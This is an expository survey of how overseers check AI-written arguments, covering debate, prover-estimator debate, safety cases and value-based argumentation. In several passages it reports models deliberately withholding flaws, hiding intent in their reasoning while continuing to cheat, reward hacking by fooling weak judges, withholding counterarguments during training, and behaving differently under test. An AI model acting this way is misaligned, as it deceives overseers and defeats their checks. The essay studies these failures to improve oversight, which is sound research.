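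Testing the reviewer on planted flaws might not reveal this, because it could catch most of the flaws people choose to plant and still miss the ones its own kind of model tends to make. A better test would use mistakes that the author model made and human experts found, then compare how many are caught by a reviewer similar to the author model and by a different one. Yu and colleagues tested models only on cases written by people. The low agreement between their models doesn't show that a mix of models would solve the problem, because reviewers can give a case different scores and still miss the same flaw.

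A model might also notice a flaw and deliberately not report it. If the model that wrote the case is misaligned, a reviewer with the same training may share its unwanted aims. Barrett and colleagues raise a related worry that when companies use AI to build the tests, monitors and logs for checking later models, a misaligned model could weaken those checks.

Using an AI reviewer from another company should help, though companies train their models on much of the same text. Overseers can also give the reviewer a checklist that doesn't come from a model. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues drew one up in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), sorting defeaters from published safety arguments into seven broad kinds, including logical fallacies, unreliable evidence and changes in a system's surroundings. The list comes from only six safety arguments, so it could easily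 miss problems peculiar to AI.

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping a card for each doubt about an assurance case. The card records which person or program raised the doubt, what expertise they had and, if anyone dismissed it, why. An overseer could then quickly see whether the same model had written the case, raised all the doubts and dismissed them.

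## Do structured arguments help overseers catch errors in an AI's reasoning?

An overseer who can't follow an AI's whole argument may still be able to judge a small piece of it. Researchers have tried two ways to isolate such pieces. One is to split the argument into steps and have people check each step without seeing the others. The other is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI models argue for opposite answers and narrow their disagreement until a person can settle it.

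### Checking each step separately

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested checking the steps of an argument separately, using claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then made the best case for the claim, with quotations supporting each subclaim. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The claim failed if any step scored too low.

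The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When judges rated the steps of the fuller arguments, the best scoring rule accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose that rule after seeing the results, and the rule rejected a claim if almost any judge put any step below 23%. A more ordinary rule required about three quarters of the judges to rate each step above 50%. It accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones, because the judges disagreed too much about the same steps.

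In eight of those nine false claims, judges did not notice that evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but the reviewer was actually glad about its artistic treatment of history. The second expert could answer only with quotations, so they could not point out the missing link. Applying the "rabbit rule" from argument mapping would not have revealed the gap either, because every important term in the claim appears in one of the subclaims.

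Later work has studied how people read the step-by-step reasoning that models write before they answer. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a display that marks suspect steps and draws lines to the later steps that depend on them. One of the 16 people who tried it noticed that some marked errors had no long chain of dependent steps, apparently because the model had repeatedly gone back to correct them. An overseer could safely spend less time on those errors.

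Even when an argument is structured, people may disagree about which steps to check. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compared several ways of laying out a model's reasoning. Structure helped readers notice where the reasoning changed direction. But on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 on which steps were most important, and from 0.05 to 0.48 on which steps supported which. If two overseers each had time to check only five steps out of fifty, they would probably often choose different ones.

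Splitting an argument into parts also has a drawback when the overseer only wants a verdict. According to *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), programs that judge a mathematical solution as a whole remain hard to beat at deciding whether to accept it. They do worse on long solutions and when someone needs to know where the error is.

### Two models argue and a person decides

In a debate, the opponent chooses which part of the work to challenge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has written a large change to a program. A second model claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces through the function and cites the documentation of a library the function uses. The second replies that the version of the library in use differs from the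 documentation. A person can then check the version without reading the rest of the code.

Early experiments with people gave mixed results. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) found no benefit from adding counterarguments to the arguments for two rival answers. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate reading comprehension questions before a judge who couldn't read the passage. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% under "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for one answer that is wrong half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% with no help.

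In the 2023 and 2024 experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't, so some of the gain may have come from the debaters' quotations, which would help a judge even if nobody argued well. Another 2024 study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, tested weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and code. When the debaters had no hidden text, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

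Overseers usually have one model's answer and its argument for that answer, which is similar to consultancy. So comparing debate with consultancy matters more in practice than comparing debate with no help.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison with 507 people and no hidden text. The debates concerned ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic airliners and "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns per side of up to 100 words each. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading the debate, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the subject.

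| Judges and method | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| People, debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6 | 58.4 |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted voting | 45.8 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3 | 79.0 |

The 16-point gain in the first row is the main result and is unlikely to be chance, but it is partly an effect of where the judges started. Judges who start at 41% accuracy would move towards 50% even if a debate only confused them into guessing. They ended at 58%, which is better than guessing, but an overseer with that accuracy is still wrong on about two questions in five. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carries over to related points, but their test gives a p-value of 1.0 for that row, which is no evidence of an effect.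 The improvement from weighted voting is more encouraging, and suggests that an important decision should have several judges.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports higher scores on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people already had firm opinions. After debates, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and language models prompted to imitate them were right 78.5% of the time. Scoring both groups required claims with agreed answers.

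### Rhetoric, critics and judges

A debater can also win by exploiting a judge's weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, wrote debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, contain fallacies or rely on facts the judge had seen first. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The changes shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side, whether or not that side was accusing the right suspect.

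None of the four tricks had a statistically significant effect alone, though all four estimates were in the same direction. The researchers kept only speeches that swayed at least one of six model judges, so a random piece of jargon would probably have less effect. But a model trained to win debates would also search for whatever sways judges. A neutral program could put both sides' points into short boxes on an argument map, which might remove the advantage of length and jargon. The study didn't test this, and any fallacies would remain.

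In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. The stronger model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and the weaker model then judged the answer. The critic raised the judge's F1 score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings, including Claude Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6, and made no difference in the other two.

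Pairings succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's objection. In the failures, judges relied on the critic's account and summarised it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer could check both conditions in advance on problems with known answers. Removing the later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique may provide most of the benefit with much less reading.

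In *Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning*, Ranaldi and Ranaldi (2026) change the debaters' task by having two expert models defend only answers they favour. A third, blind model picks the winner by weighing the arguments on each side. This consistently beat relying on one expert across six tasks, which covered several languages and included images as well as text. Ranaldi and Ranaldi also used a weaker model's verdicts to train the experts. A debate starts only when the experts disagree, so a mistake they both make goes unchallenged, and shared mistakes are likely if the experts learned from similar data.

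*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the models work together to resolve their disagreement instead of competing. Non-expert model judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method, compared with 49.2% with standard debate. However, cooperation offers less protection if one of the models is trying to mislead.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Suppose an AI gives a 100-step argument that a chemical plant is safe, and every step must be right for the argument to hold. If each step independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that they are all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument probably contains a flaw. But any single step an overseer examines is 99% likely to be right. To be 95% confident in the whole argument, the overseer would need to be about 99.95% confident in each step, and few judgements about chemical plants can be that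 precise.

Checking every step doesn't necessarily help, because checkers make mistakes too. If people wrongly reject only 2% of sound steps, they will reject a flawless 100-step argument 87% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If they become more lenient to avoid this, they will miss more real flaws. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore states its guarantees in terms of two error rates that each user must supply: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check wrongly.

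Debate has a related weakness, the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it came up in experiments. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, exactly one is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. The honest debater has to attack a particular step and will pick a sound one 99 times in 100, in which case the judge sees the honest debater make a false accusation.

Factoring large numbers is a clean example. A quick test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. Let N be the product of two very large primes. A dishonest debater claims that N is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and N into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can run the quick test and see that the claim is false. But the honest debater has to name a range that contains a factor, and no known method can find one in a reasonable time.

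In this case the judge can demand a primality certificate like the one Claude produced for 474,397,531. Only prime numbers have such certificates. But nobody knows of a comparable certificate for "this plant is safe", so the overseer has to take the argument in whatever form the AI chooses.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which the honest side never has to find the flaw in an argument. One model, the prover, makes the argument, and a second model, the estimator, only states how likely each part is to be true.

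1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. The prover breaks the main claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
5. The prover breaks that subclaim down in turn, and they repeat the process until a person can judge what remains.

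If the prover correctly identifies whether a probability is too high or too low, it gains points in proportion to the size of the error. If it picks the wrong direction, it loses points. The estimator's score is the reverse of the prover's.

In the earlier example of the number N, the prover might divide the possible factors into four ranges, only one of which contains a factor. The estimator can't tell which, so it gives each "no factor here" claim a probability of 75%. It also states that exactly one of the four claims is false, so it can still give "N is prime" a probability of zero. If the prover bets that one of the 75% figures is too low, it wins 0.25 points three times in four and loses 0.75 points once in four, so on average it gains nothing. It could gain only if it knew where the factor was, and then the flaw would no longer be hidden.

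Under the main theorem, an honest prover can guarantee itself a positive average score, whatever the estimator does. If the prover is dishonest, some estimator with not much more computing power than the prover can limit the prover's average score to roughly what it earns from the questions it answers correctly. So when the prover chooses its best strategy, given that the estimator will respond well, its answers are almost always right.

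The first half depends on assumptions that many real arguments won't meet. The prover must be able to answer every subclaim it might have to defend, people must judge the final small claims correctly, and the argument must be "stable". An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong.

For example, suppose eight of twelve studies found that lower speed limits reduce injuries, and the conclusion is that most of the studies found this. Two of the eight would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If two of the eight are chosen at random to be wrong, each has a one in four chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 4. If a claim needs all of its 100 subclaims to hold, a single wrong subclaim is enough to make it fail, so ρ is 100.

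The guaranteed score for honesty is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels of subclaims. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/256, and the estimator needs more computing power to preserve such a small margin. The computing power needed also grows with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is about 4,000 for four subclaims and a billion for ten. The method therefore suits conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence much better than long chains where every link must hold, such as Argument A about the speed limit. Given an unstable argument, the method errs towards rejecting it even if the conclusion is true, which is the safe way to fail.

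An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the current authors found and fixed the mistake.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce the honest strategy. Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*, 2026) trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long passages. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou blame a basic mismatch between the theory and the way models learn, and say the small size of their models isn't the whole explanation. But both roles used a model with only about a billion parameters, which sometimes failed to output a valid probability, so the experiment is weak evidence about what frontier models could learn.

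### What the safety case leaves open

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked out what else would have to be true before a company could rely on this kind of training. They consider an AI that does research inside an AI company, in a data centre with no outside connection. Their safety case has four main claims: that the model has learned to play the debate game well, that playing well means giving correct answers, that this will continue in use, and that the remaining mistakes can't add up to a disaster. They don't think anyone can make the case convincingly yet.

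Several of the gaps concern whether debate finds the truth at all:

- A model might deliberately avoid trying good counterarguments during training, so that training never reinforces them. Nobody knows how to rule this out.
- People must have no systematic bias in judging the final small claims. Random mistakes average out over many debates, but shared prejudices don't.
- Buhl and colleagues had no evidence that the relevant arguments would be stable, and left that box in their diagram empty.
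- A debater could use a word in one sense in one subclaim and in another sense elsewhere. A person who sees only the last piece of the argument can't notice this.
- Some truths may be knowable only through long experience with similar cases, so that nobody can set out a step-by-step argument for them.

The word's shift in meaning is the same fault as in the Desert Bank example, where a logic program treated two kinds of bank as one. Debate makes this fault harder to catch because it is designed so that the judge doesn't have to read the rest of the argument. Buhl and colleagues note that other forms of debate allow cross-examination, which would expose the inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate doesn't. A program could help by listing every use of a disputed term for the judge.

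Buhl and colleagues also limit their case to settings where a few mistakes do little damage, and exclude questions that involve value judgements. A low average error rate is much less useful to an overseer who must make one irreversible decision.

### Scoring arguments by predicted judgements

People can judge only a tiny fraction of the steps that AI systems could write, so in 2022 Tor Økland Barstad proposed relying on predictions of their judgements. An AI would present its case as a network of small arguments, and a program would score the network using predictions of how human reviewers would assess each argument. Reviewers would assess a sample to test the predictions.

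Barstad also suggested that developers test the scoring rules by asking the AI for high-scoring networks for a claim and for its opposite. If the AI can supply both, it can persuade people of a falsehood under those rules. The developers should then tighten the rules, for example by banning kinds of steps that reviewers have often misjudged.

This test is the most valuable part of the proposal, because it can expose a bad checker even when no one knows the right answer. It has two weaknesses. An AI could preserve a loophole by pretending it can't write the second network. On a contested question, honest people can build good networks for both sides, as with Argument A and Objection D, so a strict rule might reject both.

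Even a score that perfectly predicted what reviewers would think would reproduce their mistakes, and Ought's judges varied so widely that it is unclear whose judgements the program should predict. An obfuscated argument would also score well, because each of its steps is likely to be true. The program could multiply the steps' probabilities, but it would then give long honest arguments low scores too.

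### Does the argument show why the AI reached its conclusion?

Suppose the speed-limit adviser recommends 30 km/h, and its argument passes every check on its structure, inferences and premises. The adviser may still have chosen that answer because the person asking seemed to favour it. The reasons in the argument would then differ from the operative reasons, the ones that caused the AI to reach its conclusion. The checks would not reveal this, because the argument is equally good either way.

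Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can leave out something that influenced the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may mention such influences more often, but overseers can't assume that they do.

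Readers also misjudge which steps in a model's written reasoning affect later ones. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) asked people which earlier sentence had influenced a later one, and compared their answers with the measured effects of changing the text. People were right about 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so a sentence that looks crucial to a reader may have had no effect on the model's answer.

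Whether this matters depends on what the overseer needs to know.

| The overseer's question | Is a good argument enough? |
|---|---|
| Is this theorem true? | Yes, if the proof checks and the statement is right |
| Should the city cut the limit? | Mostly, if others check the premises and look for omissions |
| Did the AI refuse this loan because of the applicant's race? | No |
| Will the AI's next recommendation be sound? | No |
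| Is the AI covertly pursuing aims of its own? | No |

An overseer doesn't need to know why Claude tried a particular lemma in its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It is less clear that they can ignore its motives when it argues about the speed limit. A bad motive doesn't make a good argument worse, but it affects what the AI leaves out. An overseer who suspects that the AI is trying to please should look harder for missing objections, perhaps by asking a different model.

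A flawless financial argument does not justify refusing the loan if the bank would have lent to a white applicant with the same finances. The better test is to change only the applicant's race and see whether the decision changes. This gives evidence about what caused the decision without relying on anything the AI wrote, although an AI that recognised the test could behave differently during it.

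People's stated reasons can differ from their motives too. Courts partly address this by making judges publish reasons that a higher court can examine. This works for deciding whether one judgment should stand, but less well for deciding whether to let the same judge hear a thousand more cases, which is closer to the decision a company makes when it deploys an AI.

### What happens when models learn to pass the check?

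Developers often want to train a model on the same checks they use to oversee it, since a model that writes better arguments is more useful. But this training rewards any argument that passes, including those with errors the checker misses.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that, while penalising a model for taking shortcuts in one training run, Google mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. The model then openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by reading the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working much better than it was. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found a similar pattern in 2025, when they deliberately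 penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning. The model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating, and they advised developers against putting such strong pressure on a model's reasoning.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to convince a weaker model that its solutions to mathematics problems were correct. They kept the right answers out of the training and used them to measure accuracy. The Gemini model's accuracy improved at first, then fell while its rewards kept rising, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the weaker model accepted.

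Adding a critic that argued against each solution largely prevented this decline. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but staying near the peak matters more, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training. When the researchers made the judge weaker, the model learned to fool it sooner, but an extra round of debate made up for this.

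In early runs, however, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though they acknowledge that the limit also stops the critic from making some useful points. They think a critic will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers take steps like this. They also cite a similar experiment by another team, in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

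Lean's kernel holds up much better under this pressure. Apart from rare bugs, it accepts only correct proofs, so training a model to pass it makes the model better at mathematics. Checks on informal arguments have far more gaps. A model rewarded for valid translations could learn to add convenient premises, and a model rewarded for answering every critical question could learn to write relevant but weak replies.

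Developers can protect some of their checks by never using them in training. They could then have experts look for real errors in a sample of arguments from before and after training. If more arguments pass but the experts find just as many errors, the model has learned to satisfy the check without making fewer errors. The reserved checks will also gradually lose their value if developers keep discarding models that fail them and releasing those that pass.

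## What can be checked when people disagree about values or evidence?

A council could split over an AI adviser's advice even if the adviser made no mistakes, because the members have different priorities. The philosopher Chaïm Perelman thought this was normal in law and politics. He wrote that people oppose each other over a decision because they disagree about which rule applies, which aims matter, what values mean and how to interpret the facts, not because someone has made an error of logic.

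A checker is more useful for finding the source of such a disagreement than for ending it.

| Source of dispute | In the speed-limit exchange | Can a checker locate it? | Can a checker settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Did injuries fall by 20%? | Yes, if both sides write down their premises | Only by calculation or look-up |
| Weight of evidence | Do the comparison roads answer the worry about a bad year? | Yes, if both sides state how strong they think each argument is | No, but it can show whether the verdict depends on it |
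| Meaning of terms | What makes two cities "similar"? | Only if someone gives each meaning its own symbol | No, but it can try each meaning |
| Values | Are fewer injuries worth longer journeys? | Yes, if someone labels each argument with a value | No |

To locate a dispute, someone has to match each objection to the part of the argument it challenges. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Value-based Argumentation* describes an argument scheme of the form "in these circumstances, do this, to bring about new circumstances that achieve a goal and promote a value", with 17 critical questions for challenging such an argument. Objection B denies that the action has the stated consequences, and objection D points to a side effect that harms another value. A resident who thought road safety was none of the council's business would be questioning whether the value is legitimate. Once a person or a language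 model has matched the objections to the critical questions, a program can sort the disputes by type.

### One graph, two audiences

Trevor Bench-Capon added values to Dung's argument graphs. As Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, explains, one argument can attack another without defeating it. Someone who wants higher taxes for the sake of equality can agree that enterprise deserves a reward and still not change their mind. The framework adds three things to a graph:

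- Each argument promotes one value.
- An audience is a ranking of the values.
- An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. Otherwise it succeeds.

The program deletes the attacks that fail and then applies Dung's rules as usual.

In the speed-limit exchange, A promotes safety and D promotes time. B and C are factual arguments about what happened in other places. Atkinson and Bench-Capon give such arguments the value "truth", which every audience must rank first. This rules out wishful thinking, such as dismissing an awkward fact because one cares so much about safety.

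| Audience | Attack that fails | Arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks safety above time | D on A | A and C |
| Ranks time above safety | A on D | C and D |

These are the two preferred extensions of the original graph, now each with a reason for choosing it. The council gets a conditional recommendation rather than a single verdict. It should cut the limit if safety matters more than time, and keep it if time matters more. In both cases, it should accept C and reject B.

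The report can also show which evidence matters to whom. As before, A fails without C, so even people who put safety first should keep the old limit if C is wrong. People who put time first would keep it either way. So a council that leans towards safety should investigate the comparison roads before debating values.

If B and C attack each other and seem equally strong, no ranking of safety and time can break the tie, because both arguments are about facts. The council then has to weigh the evidence in some other way.

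### What every audience accepts

Bench-Capon calls an argument "objectively acceptable" if every audience accepts it, however they rank the values. C qualifies easily because nothing attacks it. A more surprising example comes from Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident. He enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out, and uses some of hers. There are four arguments:

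- **Necessity** (life): Hal may use someone else's property to save his life.
- **Trespass** (property): it is wrong to infringe Carla's property rights. This attacks necessity.
- **Compensation** (property): if Hal pays Carla back, he has not infringed her rights. This attacks trespass.
- **Poverty** (life): Hal may take the insulin even if he is too poor to pay. This attacks compensation.

For an audience that puts life first, the poverty argument defeats the compensation argument. The trespass argument is then accepted, but it is too weak to defeat the necessity argument. For an audience that puts property first, the compensation argument is accepted and defeats the trespass argument. Both audiences conclude that Hal was justified in taking the insulin, though they disagree about compensation. Dung's original rules, which ignore values, would reject the necessity argument. An overseer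 could compare audiences in this way to find decisions that people with opposite priorities can both support.

But "objectively" is a strong word for this, because "every audience" only means every ranking of the listed values, applied to the listed arguments. In the earlier paper, Bench-Capon drew the same case with six arguments, including one that Hal had endangered Carla's life by using her insulin. In that version, no audience accepts the necessity argument.

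Rankings are also cruder than most people's values. An audience that puts safety first would accept a limit of 10 km/h as readily as one of 30, because the ranking doesn't reflect how much a change improves safety or lengthens journeys. There may also be many rankings to try, since ten values can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways.

A council contains several audiences, and it can't always merge them. Suppose three members rank their values from highest to lowest. One ranks them safety, time, cost; another time, cost, safety; and the third cost, safety, time. Majorities then prefer safety to time, time to cost, and cost to safety, so majority voting doesn't produce a consistent ranking. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) studies ways to combine audiences, but a council may learn more from seeing the separate verdicts.

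### Disagreements without common ground

Bench-Capon assumes that people all recognise the listed values and differ only in how they rank them. The philosopher Robert Fogelin argued in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (2005, first published in 1985) that some disputes lack the shared background that argument needs.

Fogelin thought that arguments work only when both sides share a background of goals and ways to settle disputes, which people rarely mention. Two shoppers can argue about whether to buy the fish or the ice cream last because both want fresh fish and frozen ice cream. Two baseball fans can settle a dispute by looking in the record book because both trust it. In a deep disagreement, the two sides dispute the background itself.

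One of Fogelin's examples is racial quotas. Opponents say quotas are unfair because they help some people who never suffered from prejudice and burden some who never gained from it. Supporters reply that the white majority was prejudiced against black people as a group, so the group has a claim to redress. Both sides can agree on all the history and statistics and still disagree about whether groups can have moral claims. Fogelin argued that stating these assumptions openly wouldn't help, because each belongs to a whole system of beliefs and ways of living. He concluded that reason can't resolve such disputes.

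Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, rejects that conclusion, arguing that one way to resolve a disagreement rationally is for both sides to suspend judgement. This works well for philosophers, who can leave the question of group claims open indefinitely, but it is less useful to a council, because leaving the speed limit at 50 is also a decision. Wright and a co-author distinguish Fogelin's claim that argument can't settle some disputes from the more radical claim that nothing rational can. A council could accept the first claim and still have good reasons to hold a vote or try the lower limit for a year.

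Davson-Galle (1992), in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, agrees with Fogelin that some disagreements can't be resolved rationally, but thinks they may concern a single proposition rather than a whole system of them. If so, a checker can help by running the quota argument with and without the premise that groups have moral claims, and showing everything that depends on it. If Fogelin is right that whole systems are in dispute, changing one premise would leave most of the disagreement unchanged.

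Adams (2005), in *Knowing when Disagreements are Deep*, asks how people could tell that they are in a deep disagreement. It seems hard to tell without arguing until no ordinary mistakes are left, and a checker could speed that up. Fogelin accepted that people can argue well or badly even when their disagreement is deep.

### Who chooses the words?

Whoever writes the list of values can decide a dispute before it starts. Suppose most people hurt on the city's roads are walking or cycling, while drivers get most of the time saved. A resident might object that this is unfair. The speed-limit graph includes only safety and time, so it has no place for that objection, and filing it under safety would leave out the unfairness. The labels also matter, because "time" sounds more trivial next to "safety" than "freedom to travel" does.

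Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat the choice of values as part of formulating the problem. Some researchers have borrowed lists from psychology, such as Maslow's hierarchy of needs. A general list often fits a particular problem badly, but it has the advantage that nobody could have designed it to favour one side of the dispute at hand.

Written rules can favor one side in the same way. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) proposes judging an AI content moderator by whether its decisions follow from a platform's rules rather than whether they match human labels. A decision counts as indefensible if its reasoning relies on a concept that the rules don't contain. This test is reasonable for a moderator whose job is to apply the rules, but under it a user can never win by arguing that the rules themselves are unfair.

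Scoring guides raise a similar problem. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which draws on military wargaming, points out that an AI judge and the author of its scoring guide decide what an evaluation measures. It recommends using a panel of judges and reporting their disagreements instead of averaging their scores.

The AI adviser should not choose the vocabulary for its own recommendation. Vasileiou and colleagues propose that people set the values while the AI connects claims to evidence, but an AI that labels the arguments could still tilt the result, for example by filing D under "convenience". It would be fairer to let each side name its own values, add to the list at any time and confirm that the graph represents its argument correctly. If the sides can't agree on a vocabulary, the council can run the graph with each one and see whether the verdict changes. These steps don't protect people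 who never hear about the consultation.

### Testing models when nobody agrees on the answer

Researchers can test whether an adviser is consistent without deciding what it ought to advise. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, measured four properties:

- **Stability:** rewording a situation should not change the decision.
- **Monotonicity:** as the stakes rise, the decision may change once, but it should not go back and forth.
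- **Decisiveness:** the model should not act one way half the time and the other way half the time.
- **Pareto viability:** if everyone affected prefers one option and the relevant authorities permit it, the model should choose it.

They tested nine models in three invented situations. In one, a company's AI agent detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for a legal review. Each situation had five wordings and five levels of stakes, and each model faced every combination 100 times. At one level of stakes, rewording alone changed how often a model took a particular action by as much as 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, the largest such change was more than 50 points. No model had all four properties in all three situations.

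Models with opposite policies can score about the same on this test. When a bank's customer asked about its use of personal data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always gave the details, while Kimi K2.6 usually followed an instruction to send a link instead. They scored 0.81 and 0.80 out of 1. The test still depends on moral judgement, because someone had to decide that the five wordings didn't differ in any way that matters. Libert and colleagues warn that training models on the score might make them rigid.

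Other researchers look for contradictions between a model's answers. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) translates a model's answers about dismissing an employee into modal logic. In one answer, following company policy rules out looking for alternatives, while in another, looking for alternatives is always a duty. The formulas conflict, but the conflict may come from the translation, which may have turned a casual "you should consider alternatives" into a universal duty. A model can avoid contradicting itself by never taking a position, so *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) measures both whether models commit to an answer and whether their answers are coherent.

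### Is a good defence evidence of a right answer?

In the test by Henselmans and colleagues described earlier, nine models defended their verdicts on 200 moral dilemmas against critical questions, with no answer key. The same group ran the consistency test on the same models, so the results can be compared.

| Model | Defences that failed (%) | Average consistency score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0 | 0.53 |
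| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3 | 0.61 |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 0.61 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3 | 0.75 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 12.8 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8 | 0.70 |

GPT-5.4 defended its verdicts best but was the least consistent. Nine models and three situations are too few to show that the two skills conflict, but the results give no sign that they go together. An overseer has little reason to trust a model's decision if the model can defend whatever it decides.

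Henselmans and colleagues also compared the reasoning that models wrote before a verdict with the justification they gave afterwards. Each model they could compare used a different type of argument in its justification than in its reasoning in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications. Someone who read only the justification could therefore label a recommendation with the wrong value. For some models, the "reasoning" was only a summary supplied by the company.

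The most direct evidence comes from *Consistency Is Not Validity*, in which De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind trained a small Gemma model to argue well about moral dilemmas. They took the dilemmas from classic novels and used the solver Z3 to confirm that, as formalised, each involved two duties that nobody could fulfil together. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma, compared them in pairs and was rewarded for the ones it judged best. Its judgements of quality were reasonable. Before this training, on a separate set of arguments, it agreed with human ratings in 78.5% of the pairs where it gave a consistent answer.

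| Measure | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options swapped places | 14.3 | 6.6 |
| Sided with whichever person told the story | 45.3 | 44.0 |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Chose the correct moral of a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 |

The model became more decisive and used words like "must" and "should" more often, but its judgement didn't improve. It got slightly worse on the fables, the only one of these tests with clear right answers. A larger model with an independent judge might do better, but the result counts against the hope that rewarding good arguments will produce good verdicts.

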